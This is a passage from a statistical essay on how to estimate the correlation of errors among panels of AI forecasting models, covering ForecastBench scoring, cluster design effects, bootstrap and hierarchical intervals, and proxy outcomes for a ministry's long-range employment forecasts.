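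Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and each asks for a single forecast of how it will resolve. While a question is open, ForecastBench updates the forecast's score every night, using its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the previous day. When the platform resolves the question, ForecastBench replaces this interim score with a final one based on the actual outcome. A judge that forecast 30% while the crowd stood at 35% would have an interim score of 0.0025, and a final score of 0.49 if the event happened.

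We can apply this method to the 100 questions if we assume the crowd always knows the remaining risk. After one year, 24 of the 94 open questions will eventually resolve yes, so the crowd forecasts 25.5% on each. The judges' mean error is −0.7 on the six resolved questions and +0.045 on the open ones. Over all 100 questions, this averages to zero, the same as the final figure. An ideal crowd would therefore remove the early-resolution bias from the judges' mean error.

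Even a crowd that made no mistakes would not make the correlation stable. On the first day, the errors measured against the crowd have a correlation of zero because the two judges' coin tosses are independent. The correlation is 0.76 after a year, 0.94 after four years and 0.95 at the end. The judges' forecasts never change, but the correlation rises because outcome noise enters the errors only as the events happen or fail to happen. Correlations should therefore be calculated separately for interim and final errors, even without the mistakes that a real crowd would add.

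Missing forecasts are another source of artificial correlation. If a model gives no forecast, ForecastBench fills in the crowd forecast from the day forecasts were due on market questions, and 50% on questions from a data series. *The copier line*, a forum analysis of 33 rounds, confirmed that the filled-in market forecasts match the market price on every resolved question. Karger and colleagues report that the top models answered every question, so the rule doesn't affect their ranking. But two judges that give no forecast on the same question receive the same filled-in forecast and the same signed error.

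Filling in missing forecasts with a default value can greatly distort measured correlation among less reliable models. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes early experiments in which the model Kimi K2.5 submitted forecasts on only 6.2% of market questions in one set-up and 82.4% in another. Failed runs in the first set-up counted as forecasts of 50%. Murphy left the results out because they didn't separate forecasting skill from the ability to submit an answer. Two judges that each failed as often as Kimi K2.5 did in the first set-up would have had almost identical errors, so a study of correlation should drop filled-in forecasts and report failure rates separately.

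### When new models replace the judges

The ministry will probably have stopped using the judges that answered its question by the time the question resolves. The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' benchmark results into a single Capabilities Index. The lead on this index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports Epoch AI's 2026 figures. At that rate, about 45 models would lead in turn during the ministry's six years. A ministry might want to replace a judge when it loses the lead, but may not have to, since the model may stay available for a long time.

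A correlation the ministry calculates in 2032 will therefore describe the 2026 panel. Whether it is also useful for the 2032 panel depends on what the ministry kept and which questions both panels answered.

Archived forecasts allow some comparisons without rerunning the old models. Murphy compared a new forecasting system with three earlier ones by taking their forecasts from two ForecastBench rounds in late 2025. But Grok 4.20 entered only the first round and Foresight-32B only the second. The two systems had no questions in common, so these data can't show how correlated their errors were.

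A ranking can get around this problem by adjusting scores for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, adjusts each Brier score this way to compare forecasters that answered different questions (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). It needs the adjustment to compare today's models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, because the superforecasters answered a single set of questions in mid-2024 and AI systems now answer others. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in this comparison, points out the difference in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. No such adjustment can produce an error correlation, which requires two judges' errors on the same question.

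The ministry should therefore have old and new judges answer the same questions for a while before it retires the old ones. It should also test a new judge against every judge that will stay on the panel. Suppose new judge N has an error correlation of r₁ with old judge O, and O has a correlation of r₂ with judge P. The correlation between N and P can then be anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

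If r₁ is 0.9 and r₂ is 0.8, the correlation between N's errors and P's can be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98, so we can infer little about it from N's close resemblance to O.

Testing on past questions saves time for short-range forecasts, but it can't test current models' long-range forecasts. If a model's training data runs to June 2026, the data may not contain the answer to a question posed in 2021 about September 2026, but it covers most of what happened in between, so the model is forecasting only about three months ahead. A five-year test would need a model whose training data ended in 2021, which would be far weaker than the models now in use.

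When there are no common questions, the model's family is only a rough guide, because Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by just a few percentage points. They also found more agreement among accurate models, so a new panel may share more of its errors than the one it replaces. The ministry could start from the average correlation of its old pairs, add a little for a shared developer, and treat the result as very uncertain. Keeping the same prompt and search system would limit the change to the model itself.

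### Does a correlation over weeks hold over years?

Judges' errors probably become more correlated as the forecast horizon lengthens. A judge that forecasts next month's employment figure can read recent factory surveys and company announcements, and its mistakes depend partly on which of these it finds. Little of today's news helps to forecast the figure six years from now, so the judge has to rely on general assumptions about trade and automation, which other models that learned from the same texts may share.

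Small differences in judges' assumptions can lead to larger differences in their forecasts over time. If one judge expects machines to replace 1% of factory jobs a year and another expects 3%, their forecasts of total job losses differ by 2 percentage points after one year and by about 11 after six. If judges have different theories of how trade policy affects employment, their errors could therefore become less correlated as the horizon lengthens.

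The signed-error correlation may not show which effect is stronger, because outcome noise usually grows too. The invented figures below split each judge's judgment error into a part both judges share and a part unique to each.

| | One month | Five years, shared assumptions dominate | Five years, theories diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared part | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Variance of private part | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
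| Outcome noise | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Judgment-error correlation | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Signed-error correlation | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

In the last column, the judgment-error correlation has fallen from 0.50 to 0.20, but the signed-error correlation is the same as it was at one month.

In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues had models forecast each event repeatedly, making each new forecast halfway in time between the previous one and the market's close. Brier scores generally improved as the close approached. Some models were more accurate than the market price early on, but the market was more accurate near the end because traders reacted faster to news. Yang and colleagues warn that raw scores at different horizons aren't comparable, since an event may be highly uncertain a week ahead and almost settled hours before it ends. Signed-error correlations at different horizons aren't comparable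 for the same reason.

These results show how accuracy changes, which doesn't determine how correlation changes. All the models read the same file, so their errors might be most correlated just before the close, when the file is most likely to lack important late news. Sports events made up 76% of the sample, and their horizons were far too short to show what happens over years.

### What long-range human forecasts show

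*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers much longer horizons. In 1988 and 1997, experts in world politics and well-informed generalists forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The last questions could not be resolved until 2022.

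Each additional year in the forecast horizon added about 0.002 to the average Brier score on nuclear questions and 0.005 on border questions. Some of this increase must be outcome noise, because more events happen in a longer period, which makes the outcomes vary more. Forecasters also shared some errors. On average, they overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes, although the underestimate was statistically significant only at five years.

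Averaging the forecasts improved Brier scores most at 25 years. The improvement equals the spread of the forecasts, so this result shows only that people disagreed most at 25 years, not that errors become less correlated over time. As an invented example, suppose the typical forecaster's Brier score was 0.05 at five years and 0.15 at 25 years, and the spread rose from 0.02 to 0.04. The gain from averaging would double, but the implied error correlation in a large group would rise from 0.60 to 0.73.

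Tetlock and colleagues also tried a more complex way of combining forecasts, designed to use information that only some forecasters have. It did best at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average did slightly better at 25. They suggest that people disagreed over the shorter periods because they knew different things, and over 25 years mostly because of random error. If so, the private part of the error grows with the horizon, but the small difference at 25 years is weak evidence for this.

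Another result points towards more shared error. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised their forecasts too little for longer periods. At a constant risk, 10% over five years implies 41% over 25. When nearly everyone underestimates how quickly risk accumulates, the error is shared and can grow with time. This error may have made forecasts on the nuclear questions more accurate, since those tended to be too high. It would be worth checking whether AI judges make the same mistake.

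These data are far too sparse to estimate a correlation at each horizon. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and 65% of their forecasts were zero, partly because the scale had no values between 0 and 10%. At 25 years, the nuclear questions had five positive outcomes, but these came from three countries' tests, because both groups had forecast Pakistan and North Korea, so those two were counted twice.

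The horizon also matters less than the topic. The companion article *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. On 25-year nuclear questions, specialists did so 97% of the time and generalists 89%. On border changes, the best result was 86%, even though the horizon was only five years. Comparing short-term questions on one topic with long-term questions on another could easily make a difference between topics look like an effect of time.

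### The existential-risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more recent, but its results cover a shorter period. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

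*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's summary, reports that superforecasters and experts made large errors in the same direction. Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. On three AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned probabilities of 7% to 20% to the results that occurred, and experts assigned 21% to 44%.

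These examples can't be used to estimate a correlation, because the institute chose them as notable surprises and the AI questions form a cluster. One of them also illustrates early-resolution bias. Forecasters predicted the year in which an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. If it had not happened, the question would still be open, and forecasters who expected a later date would have received no credit.

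The institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on risks by 2100. Good short-term forecasters can therefore disagree widely about the long term. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. This fits the idea that different theories lead to different long-range forecasts, but it doesn't show that the groups' errors are independent, since both groups' forecasts could still be too high, or both too low. The next set of questions resolves in 2030.

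### A test with the same variables

The ministry could test this directly by asking the same judges about the same variables at several horizons. It could choose 200 published series, such as factory employment, port traffic and hospital admissions, from unrelated fields and countries. On a single day, each judge would forecast whether each series will be above a stated level after one month, one year and five years. Every judge would use a fixed model version, prompt and set of documents, and answer each question several times.

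Asking for one-month, one-year and five-year forecasts on the same day keeps the judges the same. Asking for all three about a single target date would hold the outcome constant, but collecting them would take almost five years, and new models would have replaced the judges before the later forecasts.

The ministry should set each level so that a simple extrapolation of past data gives about a 50% chance of exceeding it. If it used today's level at both horizons, a steadily growing series would almost certainly be above that level in five years but might not be in one month, and this alone would make outcome noise differ between the horizons. Some difference will remain because judges have better evidence about next month, so the ministry should calculate the judgment-error correlation under several assumptions about the noise at each horizon.

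By comparing the judges' forecasts with each other, the ministry could see on the first day whether the private part of their errors grows with the horizon, but it would need outcomes to see whether the shared part does. After a year, it could compare the one-month and one-year correlations for each pair of judges. It would need to allow for question clusters, especially at the longest horizon. Repeating the one-month questions every month would add useful data, but five-year questions posed a month apart would add little because they cover almost the same period.

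ForecastBench's archive could already support a first attempt. Its data-series questions cover the same variable at eight dates, and the rounds from mid-2024 have passed their one-year dates. But outcome noise may vary with the horizon, because many of these questions ask whether a series will be above its current value, and newer models have overtaken those that answered. The three-year questions from those rounds resolve in mid-2027. If the ministry started its own test this month, the five-year questions would resolve in October 2031, a year before the ministry's employment question.

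## Estimating correlation from few resolved questions

Suppose that by late 2031 the ministry has 60 resolved five-year questions that the same five judges answered. The questions concern 12 trade disputes, with five questions on each, such as whether a tariff will take effect, whether the other country will retaliate and whether exports will fall. The signed-error correlation between two typical judges comes out at 0.6, and the ministry wants to know how far to trust that figure. (The example is invented. The calculations are approximations and assume normally distributed errors unless stated otherwise.)

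### What 60 questions are worth

The five questions about one dispute form a question cluster. If the two governments unexpectedly settle, a judge that expected the dispute to escalate will probably be wrong on all five. The design effect has the same form for questions as for judges:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)w

Here m is the number of questions in each cluster, and w is the correlation between two questions in the same cluster. With m = 5 and w = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 60 questions give about as much information as 20 independent ones, and we can call 20 the effective number of questions.

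The value of w depends on the quantity being averaged. An error correlation is the average product of the two judges' standardised errors on each question, so w describes how similar those products are within a cluster. In a simple normal model, w is the square of the within-cluster correlation of the errors themselves, so a w of 0.5 means that a judge's errors on two questions about the same dispute have a correlation of about 0.71. A judge's bias is an average of the errors themselves, so the 0.71 applies, the design effect is 3.8, and the same 60 questions are equivalent to only 16 independent ones.

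Clusters can greatly increase the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for clusters multiplied the standard error of language models' average scores by 1.10 and 3.05 on two reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, and by 1.88 on a maths test that repeats each problem in many languages. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of 1.2, 9.3 and 3.5, so a design effect of 3 is plausible, though Miller's figures are for average scores and not correlations.

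Running the judges more times on each question doesn't help much. Five runs per question would give the ministry 300 forecasts from each judge, but there would still be only 12 disputes. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were independent.

### An interval for the correlation

Estimated correlations have a lopsided distribution, because they can't exceed 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that largely removes this problem:

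z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

With n independent questions, the estimate of z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is. For ρ = 0.6, z is 0.693. With n = 20, the standard error is 0.243, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.218 to 1.169, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.21 and 0.82. By the usual formula, the five judges are equivalent to between 1.2 and 2.7 independent ones.

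The ministry has to estimate w from the same 12 disputes, so w is uncertain too. The table shows how much it matters.

| Within-cluster correlation w | Design effect | Effective number of questions | 95% interval for ρ | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 0.41 to 0.74 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 33 | 0.33 to 0.78 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 | 1.2 to 2.7 |
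| 1 | 5 | 12 | 0.04 to 0.87 | 1.1 to 4.3 |

Clustering hardly changes the lower limit on the effective number of judges, and in every row the data are compatible with a panel barely better than one judge. Clustering more than doubles the upper limit, so it mainly affects how good a panel the data can rule out.

To estimate a correlation of 0.6 to within 0.1 either way, the ministry would need about (1.96 × (1 − 0.6²)/0.1)², or 157, independent questions. With a design effect of 3, it would need 471 questions about 94 disputes. Aitchison and colleagues used 113 questions from a single tournament, which they name as a limitation. Even if all 113 were independent, an estimate of 0.6 would have an interval of 0.47 to 0.71.

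Signed errors on yes-or-no questions are far from normally distributed because they change sign with the outcome, so Fisher's interval can be too wide or too narrow. For the two judges discussed earlier, whose errors are always 0.2 or 0.4 in size and whose signed errors have a correlation of 0.9, the true standard error is only 57% of the normal formula's value. But for two judges who give yes-or-no verdicts, are each wrong 10% of the time and have a phi coefficient of 0.6, the true standard error is 2.1 times the formula's value.

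A few extreme questions can also dominate the estimate. In their study of numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič correlated the models' average errors on each problem. The mean correlation was 0.83 with the ordinary formula and 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that limit the influence of extreme problems.

### Ten pairs are not ten independent estimates

Five judges form ten pairs, but the ten correlations are not independent estimates because the pairs share judges and questions. The margin for one pair is about 0.28 with 20 independent questions. Dividing that by √10 would give a margin of 0.09 for the average of the ten, but only if the estimates were independent.

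But all ten correlations come from the same 12 disputes. A surprise settlement affects every judge's error and therefore every pair's correlation, and pairs such as A–B and A–C also share all of A's forecasts. If every true correlation is 0.6, the chance errors in the estimates for two pairs have a correlation of 0.45 when the pairs share a judge and 0.28 when they don't. The average of the ten pairs is then only about as precise as an average of 2.2 independent pairs, and its margin is 0.19.

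This would narrow the interval for the panel to roughly 0.41 to 0.79, or between 1.2 and 1.9 effective judges. But the calculation depends more heavily on the assumptions that errors are normal and correlations are equal, so the wider interval of 0.21 to 0.82 is safer for planning.

Adding judges would increase the number of pairs but not the number of disputes. Kohli had 36 pairs, but the interval for the effective number was narrow because the dataset had 1,000 labelled items. Kohli notes that the interval applies only to those nine judges on that dataset, because the calculation resampled the items and not the judges.

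### Overlapping outcomes and common shocks

So far, each question has belonged to one dispute, and the disputes have been independent. Real questions seldom fit this pattern. In *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) studied how many events a competition needs to pick a good forecaster when outcomes are related.

They start from two extremes. If all the events are perfectly correlated, a thousand of them are no more informative than one. If the events fall into separate blocks of b perfectly correlated events, m events are as informative as m/b independent ones. The last row of the table shows this second case for the ministry, whose 60 questions are as informative as 12 independent ones.

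Their general definition covers cases in between. Each event may depend strongly on up to b events, and knowing the outcomes of all the others must change its probability by less than a small amount c. In their example of US congressional elections, races in the same state influence each other strongly, while national factors affect all races slightly. The definition doesn't require events to fall into separate blocks, so one event may influence another without being influenced by it.

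Frongillo and colleagues prove that one method of choosing the winner works with a number of events that grows with the square of the cluster size, b, so clusters of five would require 25 times as many events as independent questions. This guarantee covers the worst case they allow and is far too cautious for planning. By their formula, being 95% sure of choosing, from five forecasters, one whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best would take 6.7 million events in clusters of five.

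Another of their examples is more worrying for the ministry. Every event has the same unknown probability, which is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. The best forecast for each event is 50%, but a forecaster who gives it will always look worse than one of two rivals, one of whom says 25% every time and the other 75%. The outcomes of any two events have a correlation of 0.25, so 60 such events give only as much information about an average outcome as 3.8 independent ones, and no number of them can give more than four independent ones would. A global recession could link the ministry's 12 disputes in much the same way. More disputes from the same five years wouldn't solve this, but disputes from a different period might.

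Some benchmarks deliberately include overlapping questions. Half of the 1,000 questions in a ForecastBench round for AI models combine two other questions. Karger and colleagues ask for a forecast of each of the four yes/no combinations, such as both events happening. When the questions come from data series, they ask at eight dates, so one pair produces 32 forecasts. A combined question belongs to the clusters of both its parts. An analyst can merge the two clusters or drop the combined question. Dropping it is usually better because merging can link most of the sample into one cluster.

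### Resampling whole clusters

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the result each time. It doesn't assume normal errors, and if it draws whole clusters it also allows for related questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples this way for average scores. For the ministry, the steps are:

1. List the 12 disputes, and keep all five judges' forecasts and all five outcomes for each dispute together.
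2. Draw 12 disputes at random with replacement. A dispute drawn twice counts twice, and some disputes will be missing.
3. Recalculate everything from the new sample, including each judge's mean error, the ten correlations, their average and the effective number of judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

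Keeping the five judges together makes the interval account for the dependence among the ten pairs. Step 3 matters because treating the mean errors as known would make the interval too narrow.

With few clusters, the bootstrap fails because it can only resample events that happened. If none of the 12 disputes led to a trade war, no resample contains one. If a single dispute produced most of the shared error, it is missing from 35% of the resamples, and the results split into two groups depending on whether they include it. With only three clusters, one resample in nine consists of a single cluster repeated three times.

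The intervals are also too narrow. For a simple average of normally distributed cluster results, the bootstrap interval is about 15% narrower than it should be with 12 clusters and about 63% narrower with three. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the econometricians Cameron and Miller for a minimum of about 50 clusters when using related methods. It says that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate actually have a rate of 8 to 12%. The ministry's 12 disputes are in that range, so the ministry should at least repeat the calculation 12 times, leaving out a different dispute each time, to see whether the result depends heavily on one of them.

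### Latent correlation from a two-by-two table

If the judges give verdicts instead of probabilities, the ministry can estimate the latent correlation of the scores behind them. Suppose 30 of the 60 questions resolved no. The table gives the counts of two judges' verdicts on those 30.

| | B said no | B said yes |
|---|---|---|
| **A said no** | 18 | 3 |
| **A said yes** | 3 | 6 |

Each judge wrongly said yes nine times, or 30% of the time. On a standard normal scale, 30% of scores lie below −0.52, so this is the cutoff for saying yes. If the two judges' scores were independent, both scores would fall below the cutoff 9% of the time, but both judges were wrong on 20% of the questions. A computer can search for the correlation between the scores that gives 20%, which is called the tetrachoric correlation. Here it is 0.75, compared with a phi coefficient of 0.52 for the same table. The ministry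 would then make a second table for the questions that resolved yes.

Even here, changing two answers can shift the estimate substantially. If B had been right on one of the six questions both judges got wrong, and wrong on one of the 18 both got right, each judge would still have nine mistakes, but the estimated latent correlation would fall from 0.75 to 0.56.

The estimate of latent correlation breaks down when nearly every verdict is no. Suppose each of two judges says yes only once in the 30 questions. If both say yes on the same question, the estimate is 1. If they say yes on different questions, no question has two mistakes, and the estimate is −1. Where one judge places its only yes can therefore move the estimate from one end of its range to the other. If one judge never says yes, the correlation can't be estimated because that judge's verdicts don't vary.

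Rare outcomes cause a similar problem. If 56 of the 60 questions had resolved no, the second table would contain only four questions. Li and Hai estimate a latent correlation only if both judges approve between 5% and 95% of the items and there are at least eight items of the relevant kind. These limits exclude the worst cases, but eight items are still very few.

In Li and Hai's main analysis, 18% of the estimates hit the highest or lowest number of joint approvals that the judges' approval rates allowed. Because they estimated each pair separately, the correlations were also often inconsistent with each other. For example, if judges A and B each have a correlation of 0.9 with judge C, the correlation between A and B can't be 0.2. In 77% of the committees' correlation tables, Li and Hai had to replace the estimates with a nearby set that was mathematically possible.

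An absence of shared mistakes also doesn't show that judges are independent. If two judges are wrong together on 10% of questions, there is still a 12% chance that 20 independent questions will contain no shared mistake. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about safety tests. Finding no harmful output in 520 prompts multiplies the odds that a model produces it once in 1,000 prompts, rather than once in 2,000, by only 0.77.

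### A hierarchical model

The ministry has little evidence about five-year questions but could have a great deal about short ones. A hierarchical model lets it use both, without assuming that they are the same. On Fisher's scale, the correlation for a particular pair of judges, subject and horizon could be

z = M + F + D + H

M is the overall average. F is the deviation for that pair's model families, D for the domain (such as trade or elections), and H for the horizon. The model assumes that each kind of deviation is normally distributed with mean zero and its own standard deviation. The more similar the correlations on trade and election questions are, the smaller the standard deviation of D will be and the more the model will pool data from the two domains.

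F should probably start close to zero. On items where approval was the wrong answer, Li and Hai found a latent correlation of 0.48 between models from the same family and 0.60 between models from different families. Adjusting for accuracy and domain shrank the difference to −0.06 (interval −0.20 to 0.06). Fortuna and Bertalanič also couldn't distinguish same-family pairs from cross-family pairs. But Kim and colleagues found somewhat more agreement between models from the same developer, so leaving F out would be wrong.

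H is the hard part because estimating how much correlations vary between horizons requires results at several horizons, and the ministry may have only two. In that case, it has to assume a standard deviation for H, which determines how much weight the short questions get.

This example uses the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found on 568 Metaculus questions as the short-run estimate, and the ministry's 0.6 from an effective 20 questions as the long-run estimate. On Fisher's scale, these are 1.020 with a standard error of 0.042, and 0.693 with a standard error of 0.243. The short-run estimate provides a prior for the long-run correlation, which is a distribution of plausible values before anyone looks at the long-run data. If the standard deviation of H is 0.3, the prior's standard deviation on Fisher's scale is √(0.042² + 0.3²), or 0.303, so the ministry would expect a correlation between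 0.40 and 0.92.

To combine the two, the model weights each by 1 divided by its variance. The weights are 10.9 for the prior and 17 for the data:

combined z = (10.9 × 1.020 + 17 × 0.693) / (10.9 + 17) = 0.821

This converts to a correlation of 0.68. The standard error is 1/√27.9, or 0.189, which gives an interval of 0.42 to 0.83. The table shows the same calculation under other assumptions about the horizon.

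| Assumed standard deviation of H | Combined correlation | 95% interval | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (horizon makes no difference) | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.82 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.42 to 0.83 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.24 to 0.83 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| No prior | 0.60 | 0.21 to 0.82 | 1.2 to 2.7 |

The first row looks precise only because it assumes away the main uncertainty. Spiro's figure is also only a rough substitute for the ministry's own short-run results, and its standard error here is calculated as if the 568 questions were independent. H has to cover any change between short and long questions in both outcome noise and the judges' shared misjudgment.

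Some evidence suggests that models of this type work better with small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracies, and checked how often different 95% intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the standard interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. For clustered questions, ordinary, cluster-adjusted and bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate, and estimated how much those rates varied, had the right coverage at every sample size.

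In the main simulations, however, the data came from the same model and prior as the Bayesian analysis, which gives the Bayesian method an advantage. When Bowyer and colleagues tried data that didn't match the prior, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones and often did better. Their priors were deliberately broad, so this result doesn't show that a narrow prior built from short-run questions would do as well.

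### How a wrong prior shows itself

The combined interval won't show that the prior was wrong. Suppose the long-run questions had given a correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.6. With a standard deviation of 0.3 for H, the combined estimate would be 0.43, which neither source supports well. On Fisher's scale, the interval would be as wide as before, because its width depends only on the two standard errors, not on how far apart the estimates are.

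The ministry should therefore compare the two estimates before it combines them. On Fisher's scale, the expected standard deviation of their difference is √(0.303² + 0.243²), or 0.388. The actual estimates, 0.77 and 0.6, are only 0.8 standard deviations apart. Estimates of 0.77 and 0.1 would differ by 0.92, or 2.4 standard deviations, which would be surprising if the prior were right.

With so little data, this test would often miss a prior that is moderately wrong, because the gap would exceed two standard deviations only if the long-run correlation came out below about 0.25. The ministry can also vary the prior and see how much the answer changes, as in the table above. If a conclusion holds only when the standard deviation of H is below 0.1, it depends on the assumption about horizons rather than on the 60 questions.

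### Shrinkage and one-factor models

The same reasoning applies to the ten pairs. If their estimated correlations range from 0.20 to 0.85, some pairs will look nearly independent by luck, so it would be a mistake to build a panel around the pair at 0.20. Shrinkage moves each estimate towards the average, and further when the data are noisier.

The 36 phi coefficients in Kohli's results had a standard deviation of 0.11, or about 0.13 on Fisher's scale. With 1,000 items, little of that can be chance, so it gives a rough idea of how much pairs really differ. In the ministry's data, chance alone would give the ten estimates a standard deviation of about 0.19. Each estimate should therefore keep 0.13²/(0.13² + 0.19²), or about a third, of its distance from the average. The pair at 0.20 moves to 0.49, and the pair at 0.85 to 0.70.

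This assumes that, before seeing the data, the ministry has no reason to expect any pair of judges to be more correlated than another. Two judges that run on the same base model should have their own, higher starting point, which is the purpose of F in the hierarchical model.

Another way to reduce the number of unknowns is to use a one-factor model, which assumes that one common influence accounts for all the correlation. Each judge i has a loading λᵢ that measures how strongly the influence affects it, and the correlation between judges i and j is λᵢλⱼ. Five judges need five loadings instead of ten correlations, and Li and Hai's 28 models would need 28 instead of 378. If all the loadings are equal, only one number has to be estimated.

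A one-factor model can't describe two separate groups of judges. Suppose A and B use one search system and C and D use another, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.4 between them. The model requires the A–B correlation times the C–D correlation to equal the A–C correlation times the B–D correlation, but here the products are 0.64 and 0.16. If the ministry fits equal loadings anyway, it gets a correlation of about 0.53 for every pair. That is the right average for a panel of all four judges, but it would hide that A and C make a much better pair than A and B.

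Li and Hai tested how much this matters. The latent correlations had an average size of 0.55, and a single-factor model missed them by an average of 0.11. They then used several models to predict the loss from committees' mistakes on held-out items. The separate correlations accounted for 96.7% of the variation in loss, a one-factor model with equal loadings for 90.6%, and a model with independent judges for 84.0%. But they estimated the correlations from about 200 items per subject. With an effective 20 questions, ten separate correlations would contain far more chance error, so the ministry should probably start from a common correlation and allow exceptions only where it knows of a reason, such as a shared search system.

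### What to report

A published correlation should come with enough information for readers to judge how much data lies behind it.

- **The number of clusters.** Miller recommends giving it beside the number of questions. The size of the largest cluster matters too. Sixty questions with one cluster of 49 and 11 single questions also make 12 clusters, but with a within-cluster correlation of 0.5 they are worth only about three independent questions.
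- **An interval, and how the analyst calculated it.** The report should say whether the interval allows for clusters, which kind of error it describes, and whether it applies only to the judges tested.
- **Sensitivity to the prior.** This means the result without a prior, with the chosen prior, and with at least one wider and one narrower prior.
- **The treatment of open questions.** The analyst should say how many questions are still open and whether the sample includes questions by scheduled date or by actual resolution, because early answers can distort the correlation.
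- **A rule for when the data are too few.** The ministry should write it down before it sees any outcomes.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) offers a model for such a rule in studies where people compare two AI systems' answers. The researcher collects a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, calculates how many it would take to detect a difference of the size observed, and reports the comparison as underpowered if the budget can't cover that number. In Lee's example, people prefer one system 56% of the time in a pilot of 50, so the study would need about 731 judgments. Lee stresses that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two systems are equally good.

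The pilot is the weak point because, with 50 judgments, its result of 56% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The number needed could therefore be as low as about 70 or too large for any budget. The ministry would do better to base its rule on the number of clusters and the width of the interval. For instance, it could publish a correlation for its own panel only if it has at least 50 clusters and both ends of the interval would lead it to choose the same panel. Its 12 disputes fall well short of 50 clusters, so it would publish the interval of 0.21 to 0.82 and state that the data are too few to estimate the panel's correlation and that any single figure it uses in the meantime comes mostly from short-run questions.

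## Using a proxy in place of the missing outcome

Besides asking short-run questions, the ministry could compare the judges' long-run forecasts with something it can observe sooner, such as a market price or the first year's employment figures. A measurement used in place of a still-unknown outcome is called a proxy outcome, or proxy. A proxy lets the ministry calculate the judges' errors years earlier, but it has errors of its own, which can raise or lower the measured correlation between judges.

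### Where proxies come from

The examples below are for the ministry's question about factory employment in six years. The last column matters most for measuring correlation, because a proxy that shares the judges' mistakes will hide them.

| Origin of the proxy | Example | Why it might share the judges' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Market prices and crowd forecasts | A prediction market's price in two years' time | Judges look up the price, or traders consult the same AI models |
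| Early indicators | Factory employment after one year | Judges and analysts both expect early trends to continue |
| Expert assessments | Ten labour economists' verdict after two years | Experts and models learned from the same papers |
| The judges' own forecasts | The average of the other four judges | It contains any error that all the judges make |

ForecastBench's interim scores use crowd forecasts as proxies. Companies that run experiments on their customers often use early indicators. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) studies this practice and calls the simplest version an "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-run effect on a metric using the short-run effect on the same metric, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor. An estimate of a policy's effect is also a proxy, and it has further problems.

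### How the proxy's errors change the correlation

Call the quantity that the ministry would like to compare forecasts with the target. It can be the outcome itself or π, the best probability that the available information supported. Suppose the proxy equals the target plus an error u, and judges A and B have errors a and b relative to the target. Measured against the proxy, their errors are a − u and b − u, so

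measured covariance = Cov(a, b) − Cov(a, u) − Cov(b, u) + Var(u)

The last term raises the covariance because both judges are compared with the same wrong number. The two middle terms lower it if the proxy tends to be wrong in the same direction as the judges. The variance of judge A's measured error likewise becomes Var(a) − 2Cov(a, u) + Var(u).

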